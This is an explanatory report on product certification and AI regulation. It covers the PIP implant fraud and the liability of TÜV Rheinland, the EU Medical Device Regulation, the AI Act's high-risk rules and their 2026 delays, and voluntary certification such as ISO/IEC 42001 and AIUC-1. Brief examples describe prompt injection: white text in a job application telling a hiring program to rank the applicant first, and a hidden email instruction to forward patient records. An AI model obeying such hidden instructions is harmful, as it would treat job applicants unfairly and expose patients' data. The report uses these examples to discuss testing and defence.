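- If there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand.
- The purpose of the notified body's work was to protect patients, but national law decided whether patients could claim compensation from it.

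The first two parts work poorly together because a certifier has no duty to examine the books without warning signs, but it can't find warning signs in the books unless it examines them. Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. The German appeal court had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious, and the Bundesgerichtshof was bound by that finding.

### The French courts find the warning sign

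French courts issued conflicting rulings on TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and TÜV paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015 (*Prothèses mammaires PIP*, Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018, and in February 2021 the Aix court, ruling in a related case, confirmed TÜV's liability (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

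In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault. TÜV's auditors had admitted to the police that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit, and they had inspected PIP's purchasing department between 2004 and 2009. The missing gel was therefore a warning sign in records they had already examined, and they should have responded with an unannounced visit. This would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the other gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

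TÜV replied that the comparison was much harder than it looked. PIP bought many materials for many products, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, count the implants that used it and allow for stocks left over from earlier years. This is a fair point about a year in which purchases were slightly low, but a much weaker one about a year in which PIP bought none of that gel and made 20,000 implants.

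In a second ruling on the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation examined the conduct of TÜV's French subsidiary, which had carried out audits as a subcontractor. Its auditors had noted serious and repeated problems with sterilization and complaint handling, but they played these down in their reports, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company. This looks like the effect of the same financial pressure that shaped the audits in Gujarat, although the court did not say that money was the reason.

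### When a certifier has to pay

In France, patients can now make a certifier pay if they show four things:

- The certifier had signs that the product might not comply, including signs in records it had checked.
- It did not follow them up by testing the product, examining the purchases or visiting unannounced.
- Following them up would have exposed the problem.
- The patient has the certified product, and her harm resulted from this failure.

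Women who have not fallen ill can still claim for anxiety if they had to live with the uncertainty and with official advice to have regular checks or an operation. Women outside the European Union can claim on the same basis. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings from 2024 along the same lines.

Each condition excludes some claimants. The Aix court accepted 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000, about €40 million in all, but rejected 6,205 others whose papers did not show that they had the certified model. The Cour de cassation then set the awards aside because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud had begun, whereas the missing purchases should have come to light at an audit in November 2004. An appeal court in Lyon had to decide the case again. In the other case,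 judges in Paris had held TÜV responsible only from September 2006, which the Cour de cassation considered too late.

German law is less settled. In 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled on a health insurer's claim against TÜV for €50,287 for operations on 26 women. The judges held that patients have no claim under the contract between PIP and TÜV, because PIP had signed it to get its products onto the market. Patients can have a claim in tort, however, if the certifier culpably broke its legal duties and this caused their injury. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether TÜV had done so.

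This reasoning applies to any auditor paid by the company it audits. A manufacturer can sue a certifier for being too strict, so if patients cannot sue it for being careless, the certifier's safest course is to be lenient. Liability to third parties gives the certifier some reason to be careful.

Liability could also burden certifiers too heavily. Paying €3,000 to each of 400,000 women, a provisional sum for anxiety alone, would come to €1.2 billion. One of the German appeal courts worried about unlimited liability, and certifiers facing such sums might raise their fees or leave the market. The directive required them to carry insurance, but insurance pays only up to the policy's limit. The lawsuits were also very slow. Thirteen years after the fraud came to light, French courts were still working out which women TÜV had to compensate, so the threat of a lawsuit could not replace better inspections.

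### The repair of 2017

The Medical Device Regulation, which the European Union adopted in April 2017, requires several checks that TÜV had been free to skip. For breast implants and other devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must now check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material a maker buys match the number of devices it makes. It must also audit each maker at least once a year, and at least once every five years it must arrive unannounced and test a sample of the products. In 2013 the European Commission had recommended unannounced audits more often, at least every three years. Even so, a company that doesn't know when the auditors will come has to keep its factory in order, or be ready to deceive them, at all times.

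The Regulation is also stricter about who may be a notified body. National authorities used to designate these bodies largely on their own. Now a team with experts from the Commission and other member states joins each assessment, and the applicant must show that it has enough medical and technical staff of its own. The national authority must check on each body at least once a year and review a sample of its files, and it can restrict or withdraw the designation.

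The manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier, but it may not apply to two at once. If it withdraws an application before the decision, the notified body must tell the other notified bodies. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier. The same person may generally lead a manufacturer's audits for only three years in a row, which addresses the closeness that the French court described.

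### A queue for certificates

About 80 notified bodies certified medical devices in 2012. Joint inspections after the scandal drove some out, and the rest needed a new designation under the Regulation. Only 20 had one when the Regulation took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. The number had risen to 36 by the end of 2022.

The notified bodies had far too much to do, because the Regulation covered devices already on sale as well as new ones. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022 the notified bodies had issued 1,990 new ones, and they expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline. Manufacturers were partly to blame, because many had not yet applied. They had filed only 8,120 applications, although one application can replace several old certificates.

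In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, companies reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, and more than half planned to drop some products. These were only plans, and the companies had an interest in sounding alarmed while they lobbied for more time. But Amand-Eeckhout (2026), a researcher for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's own evaluation also found delays in patients' access to devices, along with unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. Small companies had the most reason to worry. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* reports that Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, about 90 percent of them small or medium-sized.

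The European Union responded by postponing the deadlines several times. In 2023 it allowed most of the old certificates to remain valid until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. This prevented shortages but favored established products. Companies could keep selling an old device while they waited for a new certificate, unless they significantly changed its design, but they could not sell a new device until it was certified. The shortage of certifiers therefore slowed improvements more than sales. Such a rule would be much harder on an AI developer that changes its product every few weeks than on a maker of implants.

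The postponements also reduce safety. A device that stays on sale until 2028 under a certificate from before 2021 has never passed the stricter assessment that the scandal prompted.

### How much was the old speed worth?

Approval under the old directive was quick partly because the checks were not very thorough. Critics of the Regulation usually compare today's waiting times with the old ones without accounting for this. In the PIP case, the company submitted the design of its implants to TÜV on February 25, 2004, for approval in the highest risk class. TÜV issued the certificate 19 days later, on March 15, in a year when PIP bought none of the gel named in the design.

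This reply has limits, because thorough checks need not be slow. Comparing the gel with the implants might have taken an auditor a day, and an unannounced visit takes no longer than an announced one. Much of the delay after 2021 came from the demand for new clinical evidence and the decision to have fewer certifiers reassess nearly everything on the market at about the same time. The European Union could have required these quick checks immediately and phased in the reassessments as the number of certifiers grew.

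The benefits of the Regulation are harder to measure than its costs. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* reports that the Commission's evaluation found devices had become safer and the system more transparent. Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether devices are safer. Germany's regulator recorded 184 product-related deaths between 2005 and 2015, or about 17 a year, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*.

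### The reforms proposed in December 2025

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the Regulation, which it expected to save €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). Notified bodies would have to meet deadlines for their assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025). Manufacturers could rely more often on clinical data from equivalent devices, and well-established technologies would face lighter rules. A separate draft, described in Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*, would standardize notified bodies' timelines and make their prices more transparent. The main proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and Parliament was still considering it in March 2026.

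Deadlines for certifiers would help manufacturers plan, but they would not increase the number of certifiers. If a notified body has work for 100 specialists but employs only 60, a legal time limit may lead it to do less thorough reviews or turn small clients away.

The Commission would also abolish the rule that certificates expire after five years. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews based on risk. This would free scarce experts from renewing certificates for products that nobody has reason to doubt. How well these reviews would catch another PIP depends on which signs of risk the certifiers check. TÜV told the French courts that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. Certifiers relying on reported ruptures would therefore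 have had no reason to inspect PIP for seven years after it changed the gel, but if they had also checked its purchases, they would have sent an inspector to the factory in 2004.

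## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI through the kind of product law under which TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's breast implants. Before a company can sell a high-risk AI system in the European Union, it must meet baseline requirements, complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, by which a maker declares that its product complies with EU law. The Act calls this company the *provider*, and the customer that uses the system the *deployer*. In most cases the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside auditor.

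These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### How a system becomes high-risk

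Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk, both shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. Software that looks for tumors in X-rays is a typical example. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. A program that only shortens waiting times for an elevator no longer counts, but one whose failure could close the doors on somebody does.

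The second route to high-risk status depends on how a system is used. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and emergency care, policing, migration, and justice and elections. For example, a program that reads applications for nursing jobs and ranks the applicants falls under employment.

A system in one of these areas does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) applies this exception to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else makes. A program that converts resumes to a common format would probably qualify. The ranking program would not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and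 scoring applicants on how well they are likely to work is profiling.

An employer in New York can decide, without telling anyone, that the city's audit law does not cover its software. By contrast, a provider that claims the European exemption must document its reasoning before the sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities on request. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the Omnibus, would have dropped the registration requirement. Legislators kept it but cut two items from the form, including the provider's summary of why it thinks the exemption applies. Outsiders will therefore learn which of the four cases a provider relies on, but not its reasons.

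### What the hiring company has to do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself:

- *Risk management (Article 9).* The company lists the foreseeable risks to applicants' health, safety and rights, including those from misuse, and reduces them. It tests the program before the sale against metrics and thresholds that it fixed in advance. For example, it might allow the program to reject at most 5 percent of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview.
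- *Data (Article 10).* The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company has to look for bias and correct it. If it trained the program on applications to Irish hospitals and sells it in Portugal, it must allow for the differences between the two countries.
- *Technical documentation (Article 11).* Before the sale, the company compiles a file that demonstrates compliance. It keeps the file up to date, and has to store it for ten years.
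- *Logs (Article 12).* The program records events automatically. The company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which may not help an applicant who learns after a year that the program treated her unfairly.
- *Instructions (Article 13).* Hospitals must learn how accurate the program is, when it is likely to fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.
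- *Human oversight (Article 14).* Recruiters must be able to understand the program's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- *Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).* The program needs an "appropriate" level of each. It should withstand manipulation, for instance by an applicant who hides an instruction in white text telling the program to rank her first.

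Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for running the company. These must cover 13 subjects, including testing, data management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. A company that sells hiring software to hospitals, for example, would have to settle who approves an update, who investigates when a hospital complains, and what happens if the two are the same person. A small company can have simpler procedures, but its software has to meet the same requirements.

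The EU AI Act requires far more than New York does. In particular, Article 15 requires the provider to measure accuracy and publish the result in the instructions. But New York specifies the formula, while the EU Act lets the provider choose both the metric and the threshold, and requires only that someone judge the remaining risk "acceptable". If the provider does its own assessment, it makes that judgment itself.

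New York's auditors often lacked data on applicants' race. Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets a provider use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if no other data will do. The provider must delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties see it, which could make it hard to hire an outside auditor to do the same check.

If the hiring company builds its program on another firm's language model, the Act also requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the hiring company needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, a supplier that breaks this duty can be fined.

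### Who does the assessment

Many people believe that every high-risk system needs a notified body. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide for companies, calls this "widely misstated". The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page with the text and a summary, confirms that providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III must use internal control, with no notified body involved. The full rules are as follows:

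| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonized standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

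If a biometric system for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose its assessor.

For the ranking program, the company checks its own quality system against Article 17 and its technical file against the other requirements, and confirms that it developed the program as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the program. A hospital that sees the mark might assume an independent expert has tested the program. It can check by looking for a notified body's identification number after the mark, but few purchasing managers are likely to know this.

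A system can also belong to both annexes. Emergency triage software is listed in Annex III, which on its own would mean self-assessment. If the software is also a medical device, the 2026 amendments make clear that the assessment follows medical device law, which will often require a notified body. The type of assessment therefore depends on whether an older law already covered the product, even though the danger to patients is the same.

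Where a notified body does assess a system, Annex VII gives it access to the training and test data and lets it demand more tests or run its own. If these are not enough, it may examine the trained model and its parameters. It must also carry out periodic audits, but the Act does not require any of them to be unannounced, which is the same gap that PIP exploited.

The legislators' main argument for self-assessment was that certifiers had little experience with AI outside product safety. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other areas without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The second condition could prove circular, because no firm will train experts in auditing hiring software while the certificate is not required, and the resulting shortage will then be a reason not to require it.

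AI agents could make self-assessment cheaper, but an agent built on the same model as the product may miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a formula from survey statistics to this problem. If *n* agents overlook faults with a correlation of ρ, they are worth only this many independent agents:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

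With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and even a million provide less than two independent ones would. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real correlation will vary from case to case. But a provider that writes "ten agents found no bias" in its technical file may have much less evidence than it seems.

### Late standards

A harmonized standard is a technical standard that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements that the standard covers. For the hiring company, a standard could turn the requirement of "appropriate" accuracy into a test procedure that the company can follow and an inspector can repeat. Other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard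 for managing AI, do not create the presumption by themselves.

In 2023 the Commission asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft standard, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The Commission also missed its own deadline of February 2, 2026 for guidelines on what counts as high-risk. These were still a draft by the time negotiators provisionally agreed on the Omnibus, according to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions.

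The delay in standards affects providers differently. Without a standard, a provider of hiring software can still assess itself, but it has to work out alone what the law requires and may learn years later that an inspector disagrees. A provider of face recognition can no longer assess itself and must find a notified body. Late standards therefore increase demand for these outside assessors when they are hardest to find. If the standards organizations fail to produce the standards, the Commission may write common specifications with the same legal effect.

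### When the system changes

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the hiring company extends its program from ranking applicants to selecting nurses for dismissal, the program needs a new assessment. Replacing the language model inside the program would probably require one too, because the old accuracy figures would no longer apply.

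If a high-risk system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented from the start do not count as substantial modifications. Under such a plan, a company that sells a hiring program could retrain it every month on new applications. This is sensible, because otherwise each update would need a new assessment. But small changes can add up, and after two years the program might rank applicants quite differently from the version originally documented.

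If a notified body issued the certificate, it must assess any change that could affect compliance. Its certificates last at most four years for systems in Annex III and five years for products. The hiring company decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, repeats its own assessment.

### Who may be a notified body

Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may help design or sell high-risk AI, or do consulting that conflicts with their independence. The body needs liability insurance and enough permanent staff who understand the relevant kind of AI. A national authority designates the body, and the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, or two months if it is not.

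The provider usually picks the notified body and pays it. The AI Act doesn't limit how many years the two may work together, whereas the Digital Services Act sets a limit of ten. The AI Act does make it harder to shop for a lenient assessor, because a notified body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must inform all the others.

The Omnibus takes the choice away from some providers. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for any outside assessment before the system is sold. The Commission appoints a notified body and can dismiss it immediately for poor work, but the provider still pays the notified body directly. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0, for self-review, to 3, for an auditor that someone other than the audited company appoints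 and pays. An ordinary notified body would score 2, and one that the Commission appoints would score between 2 and 3. Since the AI Office's role does not extend to most regulated products, the arrangement will mainly affect biometric systems.

The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, and the Commission must keep a public list of the bodies designated for AI. Member states were slow to start designating bodies, so the European Parliament and Council tried to speed up the process. For example, a body that already certifies medical devices can now make a single application where device law provides for one. One AI designation will cover all the product laws for which the body is approved.

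Until then, such bodies may assess the AI in the products they usually assess without a separate designation, if their national authority has already checked their independence and competence. According to the Omnibus's preamble, this power lasts for 18 months from July 27, 2026, and the bodies must apply for that designation by January 28, 2028. The requirements for these products begin six months after that deadline. If many bodies apply at the last moment, some may not be designated in time, and their clients could face the same kind of queue as the makers of medical devices.

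### Inspections and fines

Because most providers assess their own systems, enforcement depends heavily on the national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. They can demand a provider's documentation, logs and data. They can see the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. If a system does not comply or is dangerous, they can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it. They can also reclassify a system as high-risk if its provider wrongly claimed the exemption in Article 6(3).

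An applicant who suspects unfair treatment can complain to the market surveillance authority. An equality body investigating the ranking program can also get the company's documents, but since the Omnibus it has to request them through that authority, unless another law gives it direct access. This spares companies from answering several authorities at once, but the equality body now depends on how quickly the market surveillance authority passes on its request.

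The AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI in very large platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring program based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a small vendor using the same model would answer to a national authority. The AI Office can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff, order a company to preserve data and appoint independent auditors. It can charge a company that broke the rules for the investigation. To make a company cooperate, it can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which would be up to €5 million a day for a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion.

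The Omnibus's preamble names the audits under the Digital Services Act as the first source of information about AI inside a very large platform. They are a weak source, because the auditors have given little assurance about the algorithms themselves. The AI Office will probably have to use its power to investigate on its own.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. A company that uses AI in a prohibited way can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. The limit is €15 million or 3 percent for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving false or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies. The higher of the two amounts applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, where the lower one does. A company with a turnover of €3 million can therefore be fined at most €90,000 for selling hiring software that breaks the rules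 on high-risk systems.

Notified bodies face fines up to the same limit, €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, if they lack independence or competence or do not follow the assessment procedures. This is an improvement on the implant case, where patients spent more than a decade suing the certifier. The authorities can also make a body cancel certificates that it should not have issued, and can suspend or withdraw its designation, which would be worse than a fine for an assessor with few other clients.

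### The arguments over the delay

The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to a lack of standards, guidance and national authorities. They argued that without these, companies would pay much more to comply and countries might apply the rules differently. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause.

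The Commission's first draft tied the start of the requirements to a later decision that enough standards were available, with final dates in case that decision never came. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026 but disagreed about the products in Annex I. In June, Parliament adopted the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

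Critics objected that people would go without protection while companies deployed more and more AI. The EU's data protection authorities raised this concern in a joint opinion in January 2026 and also opposed the plan to drop the database entry requirement for exempt systems. More than 120 civil society groups had already protested against the wider package of digital reforms that includes the Omnibus.

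The case for delay is strong for only some requirements. A provider of face recognition cannot get a certificate if nobody can issue one, and a company can reasonably ask what "appropriate" accuracy means before an inspector fines it. But no company needs a European standard to keep logs for six months or to write down how it tested its program. Legislators could have started these duties on time and postponed the rest. Inspectors would then have had records to examine in December 2027, when they will instead start without any.

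The rules for older systems add to the delay. A system on sale before the new date does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, and selling a single unit is enough to exempt all others of the same type. If the hiring company launches its program in November 2027, it can sell the program indefinitely without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Most software changes too often for this exemption to last, but the rule still rewards companies for rushing a product out and then not improving it, much as the extensions for medical devices favored old designs over new ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

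Besides postponing parts of the Act, the Omnibus changed its rules. AI in machinery will now follow requirements that the Commission writes into machinery law, so those manufacturers avoid a second set of procedures. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify other products whose own laws already protect people equally well, so that it can limit the overlapping duties. Other changes made the Act stricter. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The amended Article 43 also adds an explicit check of the provider's quality management system for products that a notified body assesses.

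### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before legislators had settled the text. The Commission expected the requirements to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Renda and colleagues, who did the supporting study, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup alone would cost the hiring company 6 to 11 percent of its €3 million annual revenue.

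Mueller (2021), at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Three researchers who had worked on the study replied that this misread their figures. The extra costs apply only to high-risk systems, which they estimate make up roughly a tenth of the market, and a company that already has good procedures pays much less. Their reply is convincing about the total for Europe, but neither point lowers the costs for a small company in a high-risk area that has no such procedures yet.

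All of these figures are forecasts, and measured costs will not be available until the requirements apply. They also leave out the cost of waiting for a notified body, which hurt the makers of medical devices most. The hiring company will not have to wait for one, which is the best argument for letting it assess itself.

The Act eases compliance for small firms mostly by reducing paperwork, since the technical requirements are the same for everyone. Small firms can use a simplified form for the technical file, which notified bodies have to accept, and the Omnibus extends this to mid-sized companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small one. The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms, not just the smallest, simplify parts of their quality management system, unless they have partner or linked companies. That condition stops a large group from putting its riskiest product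 into a small subsidiary to get the lighter rules.

Each member state must also offer a regulatory sandbox for supervised testing. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk fines under the Act during the test, and it can use the results as evidence in its conformity assessment. Some evidence from finance suggests that sandboxes help young companies. Cornelli and colleagues (2020) found that firms entering the British fintech sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital over the next two years than comparable firms outside it. Investors may have valued the regulator's attention to these firms as much as the advice it gave them.

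The Omnibus moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. If a sandbox opens at the new deadline, companies will have four months to use it before the requirements for hiring software begin. The AI Office may open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, and smaller firms would get priority. Companies can also test more kinds of high-risk products under real conditions outside a sandbox.

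### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in US state laws. The provider of such a model must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties do not include an outside audit.

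The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its chapter on safety agree to have independent experts evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. If they could not find evaluators, they must allow for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

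The company chooses the evaluators, and no public body has to license them. The exception for companies that fail to find a qualified evaluator is understandable because few exist, but it gives companies little reason to look hard. A company that signs the Code can cite it as evidence that it complies with the Act, but signing does not prove compliance. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission in another way that it meets the same duties.

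Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require access to it, including to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Unlike the evaluators under the Code, these experts do not depend on the developer's goodwill for access or future work.

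## Voluntary certification: ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and insurance

The EU's requirements for high-risk AI begin in December 2027 at the earliest, but many companies need outside proof of good practice sooner because business customers ask for it. They can buy a voluntary certificate, whose quality depends largely on what customers will accept. A vendor selling triage software to a hospital chooses its own certifier and would rather have a certificate that is quick and cheap to get, although one that is hard to get would serve the hospital best.

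### A certificate for the company, not the model

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. ISO/IEC (2025) define this as the parts of an organization that set its AI policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. An auditor using the standard might ask the triage vendor who approves a new release, how it assesses the risk of ranking a heart attack as non-urgent, and whether staff follow the written procedure. The auditor does not have to measure how often the program makes that mistake.

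The auditor has to determine whether the vendor has achieved its objectives, but the vendor sets them. If the vendor's objective is for its program to miss no more than 5 percent of critical cases, and its records show 4 percent, it has met that objective, even if a rival's program misses 1 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the rules on what a certified company may claim. The certificate must state that it does not authorize the company to label its products. The company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or suggest that the certifier approved the product. The rules also state that an audit of this kind "is not a legal compliance audit".

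Each certificate refers to a statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it applies. The company proposes the certificate's scope, and the certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A vendor with two products might still certify only the department that builds one of them, so the hospital has to read the scope as well as the vendor's name.

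An audit of management can also reveal problems that a test of the software would miss. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Belo's software could have passed every test the day before. A certifier must check that the client's risk assessment covers outside services its AI depends on, so a careful certifier would ask the triage vendor what would happen in the emergency department if its model supplier cut off access.

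### Who checks the certifier

ISO and IEC write the standard but do not certify anyone. Certification bodies audit companies, and an accreditation body assesses the certification bodies. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB accredited the following May. ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, the rules on certifiers' competence, until July 2025, about ten months after that first accreditation.

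BSI, Britain's national standards body, presents ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it gains if the rules drive out cheaper rivals. That doesn't make the rules wrong, and some of them are demanding. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems;
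- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years.

One year of AI experience is not much for judging whether a vendor tested its program on the right patients. The team as a whole must therefore understand subjects such as data quality and bias, and outside experts can help. The leader normally needs experience of three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but for up to two years after 2025, three information security audits are enough. This is a reasonable way to start a new field, though it lets a security auditor lead an AI audit without having taken part in one.

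The impartiality rules for certifiers are stricter than New York City's for bias auditors. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may point out a weakness but not recommend a specific solution. It may not do the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections", or suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant.

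The client still chooses and pays the certifier, which matters most when the two disagree about access to records. Before the audit, the client states which records it will withhold as confidential, and these may include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If not, it must refuse to go ahead until the client grants access, even though it loses a fee by refusing.

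Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year in between. Certifiers may visit unannounced to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up on a suspended client, but the rules do not make these visits routine. A company could therefore prepare for most audits as PIP did.

### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers and issuing refunds with little supervision. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies, audits and insures agents, according to Fieldguide (2026), a certified maker of AI software for auditors. Zeltser explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is about the management system, while AIUC-1 is about how agents behave. For example, a tester could send an agent an email with a hidden instruction to forward patient records and see whether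 the agent forwards them.

Certified companies face new tests every quarter, and AIUC updates the standard just as often. Quarterly testing suits software that changes constantly, because the latest result is at most about three months old, compared with up to a year under annual testing.

AIUC-1 does not replace the SOC 2 report that many business customers already ask for. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, explains that licensed independent accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to assess an organization's controls over its information systems. The AICPA, the professional association of American accountants, writes the criteria. A typical control is that a company cancels an employee's passwords on the day she leaves. In a Type I report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a given date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether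 they worked over a period of months. The result is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, so it can include negative findings.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would combine established assurance methods with technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step but adds that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. A review of business risk can miss harm to people who are neither the company's customers nor able to sue it.

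| | What the auditor examines | Who approves the auditor | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI | An accreditation body | Every year |
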